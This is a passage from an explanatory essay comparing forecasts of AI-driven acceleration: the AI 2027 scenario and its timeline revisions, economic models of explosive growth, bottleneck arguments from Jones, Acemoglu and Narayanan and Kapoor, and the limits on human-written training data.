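*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is a story that describes month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously worked at OpenAI, and his coauthors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people in every area, but their median dates were somewhat later.

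They have since revised their forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, they replaced their model with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because they now expected AI to help less in the meantime. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

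The latest and largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

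The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. When they keep only the simulation runs that match the new estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If they also require the runs to match an estimate of 1.2 for May, the model's dates move later, because the help from AI then appears to be growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept.

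Other people who take the possibility seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Davidson writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the METR findings moved him strongly towards an earlier date for AI automating research, but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. He argues that progress has roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck. Compute could still hold research back later, so he considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

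In a forecasting exercise reported by METR (2025), people outside this group estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In August 2025, the median estimate was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. Many of the experts seem to have doubted that even successfully automating research would speed it up that much.

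### Guesswork in the inputs

These forecasts depend heavily on the judgement of a few people. Davidson and Houlden base part of their initial speed-up on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much faster overall progress would become, the researchers gave answers ranging from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When they estimated the separate sources of speed-up instead, the average rose to 14. Since the initial speed-up accounts for most of the simulation's one-year results, how the question is asked could change those results a great deal.

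How far software can improve is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI able to automate research could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. Beyond that point, they guess how much more efficiently than a person a machine could learn.

The main works are also not fully independent. Davidson co-wrote both Forethought reports, and he and Eth helped write the September 2026 paper. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

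Davidson and Houlden accept most of this. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among their model's limitations, call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Sceptics can enter their own inputs in an online version, which makes it easy to see which assumption causes a disagreement, though not which inputs are right. Davidson and Houlden still stand by their broad conclusion that a threefold acceleration is likely and a thirtyfold one is not.

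Measurements could eventually replace some of the guesses. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms improve. To estimate r properly, researchers would also need to know how the companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running the AI systems that do research.

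## The view that acceleration will come through the whole economy

Forecasts of a software explosion assume that the number of chips stays fixed. Other researchers, many with a background in economics, doubt that AI could advance far under that condition. They still expect AI progress to feed on itself, but through investment, factories and computer hardware as well as code. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, people who stress algorithms expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who stress hardware and robots expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

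### Labour that profits can buy

An economy can spend its output on more machines, but not on making more adult workers. Twice as many factories with the same staff produce less than twice as much, so each round of investment adds less than the one before. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that labour is unusual among the main drivers of production because it is not accumulable, meaning that reinvestment can't increase it. If AI and robots could do people's work, the economy could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output to reinvest.

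Suppose a robot can do any job, including building other robots, and produces $50,000 worth of goods a year. One robot in twenty wears out each year, and technology stays the same.

| Share of output reinvested | Cost of a new robot | Extra wait before it starts work | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100,000 | none | 5% |
| 40% | $100,000 | none | 15% |
| 20% | $50,000 | none | 15% |
| 40% | $50,000 | none | 35% |
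| 40% | $50,000 | 2 years | about 22% |

In the top row, the reinvested income from each robot buys a tenth of a new one every year, so the fleet grows by 5% a year after wear. Reinvesting more or making robots cheaper raises the growth rate. Slow construction lowers it, because the robots that arrive each year were funded by the income of an earlier, smaller fleet.

AI agents can be copied much faster than robots. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models. The upper figure is about the size of the American labour force, though today's agents can't do everything a worker does.

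### When machines can do every task

Growth in the robot example is fast but steady. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, showed how it could accelerate. They treat production as a set of tasks, and automation as letting machines do a task that used to need a person. Once machines can do all the tasks, the equation for growth is short:

growth rate of output = g + sA − δ

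Here s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, δ (delta) is the share of machines that wears out each year, and g is the rate at which A improves. The top row of the table has s at 20%, A at 0.5, δ at 5% and g at zero. If A instead improves by 2% a year, growth starts at 7% and reaches 17% after 35 years, when A has doubled. Ordinary technical progress is therefore enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but at this pace it takes decades.

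In this view's founding model, growth accelerates much faster if machines also do the research. It can do so even when machines perform only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that machine work can make up for scarce human work. The model also contains the sceptics' main argument, which applies when machine work can't do this. In one such simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income.

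Erdil and Besiroglu apply the theory to explosive growth, which they define as growth of at least 30% a year in the world economy. They cite an estimate of about 0.32 for the returns to research, r, in the American economy as a whole. That is far below the threshold of 1, so automating research alone would not make the whole economy accelerate. But if machines can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output, which adds 1. As with the software and chip loops, the strengths add up, so the total is 1.32, which is above the threshold. The contribution from production could fall from 1 to 0.68 before the acceleration disappeared.

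They also ask whether growth could reach 30% with no new technology at all. This depends on the cost of an AI system that does one person's work:

highest affordable cost per AI worker = $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. An economy would then have to reinvest 20% of its output, which Western countries have done and East Asian countries have exceeded. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, however. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything. The $15,000 also leaves out robot bodies, and adding a $100,000 industrial robot for each worker would raise the required share to about 83%. Falling chip prices would lower it, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving about every two and a half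 years.

Partial automation could also produce a large one-time gain. If people still had to do a tenth of all tasks, and machine work replaced human work about as imperfectly as capital replaces labour today, output could grow as much as a hundredfold. That would mean growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, or 12% a year over forty. The calculation assumes practically unlimited machine labour for the automated tasks, which today's stock of chips can't supply.

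Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human service. They judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They warn against high confidence either way, because no one has tested the models in such an economy.

### Chips that help to make chips

AI can also improve itself through hardware in two ways. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the research that makes chips better from the physical work that makes more of them.

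| | Chip design and technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Building and running chip factories, and mining the materials |
| Main delay | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | Years to build new factories |
| Chance that this loop alone accelerates | About 65% | About 80% |
| Room to increase computing power | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

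They call the numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They give the software and chip technology loops together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops a 90% chance.

Their optimism about chip technology is based on its history. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. 80,000 Hours uses the same study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, but says that each doubling of investment brought a fivefold increase, which is only a little over two doublings. The figures seem to differ because one uses the raw record and the other a fitted estimate. Both are well above one doubling per doubling of research, but the research they count includes laboratories and equipment as well as the thinking that AI would take over.

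Chip research will probably be harder to automate than AI research because engineers pass on much of the knowledge in person, the tasks are more varied, and experiments must be done physically. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress without the one in production. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as robots build more factories, until AI systems' effective computing power doubles within months or less.

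The delays might shrink over time. Fruit flies copy their brains and bodies in days, so physics evidently permits fast reproduction of computing machinery. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nobody knows how to build a chip factory that copies itself.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, suggests that where automation happens matters more than how much of it there is. In their model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production. If AI automated an equal share of tasks in every part of the economy, a share of 8% would double long-run growth and 13% would make it explosive. The thresholds are this low partly because the model assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. Even above the 13% threshold,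 an economy could take many decades to reach extreme growth.

### A timetable of five to twenty years

In 80,000 Hours' account of the slower route, an AI chip costs about $2 an hour to run but might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do the work of a skilled office worker. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into making more chips. The guide adds that leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Revenue has kept up with the expansion so far, though better algorithms and new customers also contributed to its growth.

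AI without physical bodies would eventually run short of useful work. Once everyone has a hundred AI experts checking every small decision, another chip would earn less than it costs. Robots would then become the most valuable thing to build. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. Those robots could build solar panels, chip factories and more robots. The estimate is a guess about factory capacity, and it assumes someone has already designed a robot worth making in such numbers.

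The guide's author thinks a self-sustaining algorithmic loop is more likely than not, and presents the slower route as a possible outcome if that loop fails. The two views can also describe successive stages, in which a software explosion stalls and a slower industrial one follows.

The 5 to 20 years cover only the acceleration, which could take longer than that to begin. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil expected at least 30 to 35 years before AI drives substantial economic growth, while Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, expected 10 to 15. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu rejected an intelligence explosion but predicted an economy that eventually doubles every year or two. They have a commercial stake in that prediction because they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. All these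 forecasts predate the rapid AI progress of 2026.

### The GATE simulation

*GATE* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, simulates the economic loop in a model that anyone can run with their own assumptions. The simulated economy spends part of its output on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" that do them. The digital workers produce output alongside people and machines, and the economy reinvests part of that output. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that give people the most valuable consumption over time.

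Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model in which investment in computing exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model was announced. While automation proceeds, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year. 80,000 Hours reports that, with the standard settings, output doubles within five years of AI becoming able to do 10% of tasks. After 15 years, output is 30 times as large and growing by 50% a year.

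Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised that growth in their model could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. They then added three frictions: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation.

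The simulation is much less convincing about dates. Its standard settings gave 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call "extremely unlikely". The same settings implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that actual investment was too low, but they accept that investors may know something the model leaves out.

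GATE includes no robots and lets disembodied AI replace people at every task. It assumes that enough compute will eventually automate anything, and it doesn't model the supply or quality of training data, so it can't show whether a data shortage would delay automation. But it also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster.

### Research or ordinary work

If the feedback loop runs through the whole economy, AI doesn't need to excel at science before it matters. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary jobs will add more value than automating research at every stage.

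The main evidence for this view is American growth since 1988. Output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year. Private research accounted for 0.2 percentage points of that, and private and public research together accounted for 0.4 points, or about a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. Companies also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so there is far more paid work to automate outside research.

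The estimate that research accounts for a fifth of past growth is probably too low. In the standard growth model that Aghion and colleagues start from, better technology also makes new equipment worth buying. If we credit research with the growth from that investment, its share rises to about half. We also can't infer from research's share of past growth what a hundred times as many researchers would achieve.

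Proponents of this view also argue that research jobs are hard to automate. Epoch AI listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or running long projects with other people. By the time AI can do all that, it should be able to do most other jobs too.

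This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for AI research, which happens mostly on computers. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already completes suggest that AI companies are automating their own work unusually early. Epoch AI replies that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so its pace would still depend on getting more chips and on the wider economy that supplies them.

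### Growth without precedent

The world economy has never grown by anything close to 30% a year. Even as electricity, cars and computers changed daily life, income per person in the richest countries kept growing by about 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this history is a good reason to doubt predictions of such growth from almost any new technology. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because none of those earlier inventions made it possible to accumulate labour.

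Growth rates have also jumped before. 80,000 Hours puts growth at practically zero before farming, perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and more than 1% after the Industrial Revolution. For most of that time, economic growth raised the population, which led to more growth. This feedback stopped when populations in rich countries no longer grew along with their economies, but AI workers could restore it. The past jumps took generations or longer, so we can't infer from them whether the next one would happen within 20 years.

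Growth in East Asia has come closer to the explosive threshold of 30% a year. China sustained growth of around 10% a year and at times reached about 15%, half the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to argue that people can build factories and infrastructure fast enough for explosive growth, especially with AI to help. They also estimate that land use could expand about a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold, so neither need stop growth early. A hundredfold expansion leaves room for nearly 18 years of growth at 30%.

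China, however, was catching up, so it could buy machines from abroad and copy methods that already worked elsewhere. A world economy growing at 30% would have to make all its own machines and develop the methods for using them.

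## The view that bottlenecks will keep progress gradual

People who doubt that growth will run away can accept almost everything the optimists say about what AI does well. Their case rests on the work it doesn't do. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does 80 hours' worth of it in an instant. Someone still has to spend the other 20 hours, so the job goes at most five times faster. If AI takes over 95 of the hours, the limit is 20 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that some programs gain little from extra processors:

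speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/m)

Here p is the share of the job that AI speeds up, and m is how many times faster that share goes.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A company whose AI covers 80% of a job gains little by making the AI faster. Increasing the AI's speed from 10 to 100 times that of a human raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Extending the AI to some of the remaining work helps far more. Each time the share of work left to humans halves, the limit on the overall speed-up doubles, and if the AI does all the work, this limit disappears. Anyone who uses this arithmetic to argue that progress will stay gradual therefore needs a reason to think that humans will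 keep doing the last few per cent of the work for a long time.

### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold. The quality of the other parts made no difference. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production partly on this example. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of research underlies the equations for AI's feedback loop, now applies the idea to AI.

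In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and could speed up growth. But he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do, to delay most of the gain. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt.

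How much a weak link matters depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even when machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the gain from such unlimited automation:

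output after / output before = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here c is the share of GDP that now goes to the automated tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP. Jones and Tonetti put the share at roughly a third of GDP for all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer.

| σ | Gain in GDP from unlimited software | Gain in GDP from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
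| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 (and round the 19% down to 18%). The choice matters a great deal, as the right-hand column shows. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over produce nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the same model would give a one-time gain of about 48%, equal to about 20 years of growth at 2%.

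Jones uses radiology as an example of a weak link within a single job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today, and they earn more. Jones explained in a talk at Stanford in May 2026 that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise the pay for the remaining tasks. Drivers would not benefit in this way if a machine took over their whole job.

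### Slow explosions

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. In their model, machines improve faster than people. A task passes to machines once they can do it more cheaply, and part of the economy's output funds research that improves the machines. To measure the past pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and judge how far businesses had automated each one in a given year. They call this measurement "heroic". By their main estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

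If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the simulation rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in the version Jones presented in May. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this faster simulation starts from growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice as fast as the American economy has actually grown.

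Jones and Tonetti put the strength of the whole economy's feedback loop at 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer pattern, where a loop stronger than 1 accelerates. Jones summed up the result at Stanford by saying, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Even at 2.06, the explosion takes about 40 years, because human tasks hold output back until almost none are left.

The economy's long-run path depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If people must always do 5% of tasks, unlimited output from the other 95% would multiply total output by about 3.6, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If the historical pattern continues, the two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from growth figures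 alone which one to expect.

Jones and Tonetti think some work will stay human for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and that by 2040 the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year. On this argument, σ hardly matters once no weak link is human, and growth is limited by things like energy instead. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether robots will be able to do general physical work around the end of this decade or only in the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor's early date relies on METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, so applying them to physical work is a long extrapolation.

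*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects to the model itself, in which research improves machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding everything up. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that investors could buy in growing numbers. Jones's own remark that weak links earn high returns supports the claim that companies would target them. But plumbers and nurses have been expensive for a long time, and the historical record already includes whatever effort inventors made to replace them.

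Economists tend to agree with Jones. In the survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. When they assumed extremely rapid progress by 2030, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Disagreement about how capable AI will become accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts, so the rest must come mostly from disagreement about what capable AI would do to an economy.

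### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT, reached a much smaller estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He asked how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. As the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, the answer is the share of GDP from tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks.

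| Factor | Acemoglu's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | about 20% | Ratings from 2023 of what language models could help with |
| Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A 2024 study of computer vision |
| Saving on labour in those tasks | about 27% | Early experiments with AI assistants for writing and customer service |
| Saving on total cost | about 14% | Labour makes up a little over half of the cost |

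Multiplying the first two figures gives 4.6% of tasks. A 14% saving on those tasks raises productivity by about 0.66% over the whole decade, or 0.71% in a later version. Acemoglu then lowered the later figure to about 0.55%, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks and AI would probably save less on hard ones.

The first three figures are out of date. The 2023 ratings predate agents that can work for hours. The computer vision study estimated the cost of systems built for one job, but companies can now rent a general model. A given level of AI performance has also become far cheaper. Labour savings have probably grown too. *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, assumes labour savings of 25% from current tools and perhaps 40% later, with 15% of GDP affected within two decades. In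 Acemoglu's formula, 40% and 15% would give a gain of about 3%.

Other estimates using the same formula are much higher. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, against Acemoglu's 0.06. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from Acemoglu's own research centre, the MIT Stone Center, attributes the gap to their different inputs. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 points from data on how people use Claude, though it sells Claude. Even an extra 1.8 points would leave American growth at around 4%, far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

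Acemoglu hasn't revised the estimate. Digital Today reports from a May 2026 interview that his view had changed little in two years. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June he was still giving 0.55% and about 5% of tasks. The estimate is hard to defend as a forecast for the full decade, given how much the inputs have changed. It is more useful as a reminder that even large savings add up to little overall if they apply to only a small share of tasks.

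Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the paper sets aside the most important ways AI could affect the economy. If AI makes research more productive, doing today's tasks at lower cost is only part of the gain. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* reports that Acemoglu and the economist Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, disagree about the automation of innovation, which jobs AI can do, and how much friction will slow its use.

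Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Most optimists would agree. Acemoglu doubts that AGI is close, because he thinks today's models can't pick up on the mood of a group or connect distant fields. In an October 2026 debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he grants that models have impressive capabilities but suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence" instead of general-purpose intelligence. So he disagrees with the optimists largely about what today's AI is becoming.

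### Invention, products and adoption

Even if AI masters the remaining tasks, businesses, hospitals and governments still have to start using it. This is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades. They argue that researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations adopt those products at different speeds, and that fast invention does little to speed up adoption.

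Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners who only replaced steam with electricity gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines.

Safety concerns slow adoption further, because hospitals can discover some failures only by trying a tool on real patients, which they have to do carefully. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

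Hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT within three years, which seems to be a counterexample. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that making a model available isn't the same as getting people to adopt it. A company can offer a new model to everyone on the day it is ready, but people take much longer to change how they work.

Optimists answer that sufficiently capable AI would do much of the adapting itself. It could read a company's manuals, learn its software and join its meetings like a new employee, and firms that used it would undercut those that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the question in a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027* in November 2025. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people at practically all cognitive work, and that such AI would not be normal if companies built and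 deployed it within a few years. They disagreed about whether it would come that soon.

Slow adoption matters much less for AI research than for the wider economy. An AI company invents the method, builds the tool and uses it itself, so it doesn't have to persuade an outside institution, such as a hospital, to adopt it. Technology in general could therefore advance slowly while AI companies used AI to improve AI almost unhindered.

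### Checking the work and choosing the goal

As people delegate larger goals to AI, they are increasingly left with deciding what they want and judging whether they got it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this work to make up a growing share of human jobs, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running and monitoring machines.

Checking AI's work limits speed just as any other task left to people does. Suppose AI instantly does 100 tasks that would each take a person an hour. If someone spends six minutes checking each result and an hour redoing each of the five that are wrong, the batch takes 15 hours instead of 100, a speedup of about 6.7 times. If the AI made no mistakes but people still checked everything, the speedup would be only ten times. Checking one result in ten would raise it to 100 times, but people would have to trust the AI before they checked so little.

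Six minutes is optimistic for open-ended work, since judging a research plan may take about as long as writing one. The problem also affects AI research. Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste", a poor sense of which ideas are worth trying, as one reason AI might help with only some parts of the process. If so, adding more AI researchers without adding people with taste would bring diminishing gains.

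Salvaggio argues that we can't assume the gains from reinforcement learning extend to choosing research directions. Running more agents may not help either, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares this to the howl of feedback when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker.

One AI model can review another's work, though, and companies can train models on records of how their best researchers choose experiments. A reviewer with the same training as the model it reviews may miss the same mistakes, so reviews still need an independent standard. Sceptics think that for open-ended questions only human judgement or slow experience can supply one. Optimists think results can supply it, because an improvement in the next model shows that the experiment was a good choice.

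The optimists have the stronger argument about AI research, because feedback there is fairly quick and a person needs to set the goal of "a more capable model for less compute" only once. Other goals need more human attention. For example, an AI system that designs a railway still has to ask the city's residents where they want the stations.

People may also choose to keep the final say. Jones warns that weak links could bring AI's harms sooner than its benefits, since damage to one link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. That is a good reason to have a person approve important decisions even after AI makes those decisions better than people do. Approval would take time, and a company that skipped it would move faster than its rivals.

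## Whether the supply of useful training data can keep growing

The three views differ on what capable AI would do to research and the economy, but all depend on AI becoming more capable, which takes more data. For years developers got more data by copying ever larger parts of the internet. They can't do that indefinitely, because people write new text much more slowly than companies have enlarged their training datasets.

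### What more data buys

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summed up the results in an equation that researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. (A and β have nothing to do with the same letters in the research equation.)

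Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28, so doubling the data cuts the third term by about 18%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected β is 0.37, which makes the cut 22%. The table uses their version.

| Training text | Loss from limited data | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
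| 100 billion tokens | 0.197 | |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.085 | 0.112 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 0.016 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold increase in data removes 57% of the remaining data-related loss, so steady progress requires data to keep multiplying. The bottom rows are extrapolations, since the original models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

Lower loss tends to bring more capability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model trained with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on four times as much data, and it scored 67.6% on a test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

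The law also implies that parameters and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so ten times the compute requires roughly three times the text. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion.

### The stock of human text

In Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues give the best-known estimate of how much text there is. They estimate that Google indexes about 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or about 510 trillion tokens in total after allowing for uncertainty. They judge that only 10% to 40% of this is good enough to use, then multiply by three to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

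The largest datasets at the time held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues' median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers "overtrain", which means training a fairly small model on more text than is optimal under the scaling law so that it is cheap to run.

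Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold something like a quadrillion tokens of private text, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would violate people's privacy. Paying people to write would be worse value. Ten million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

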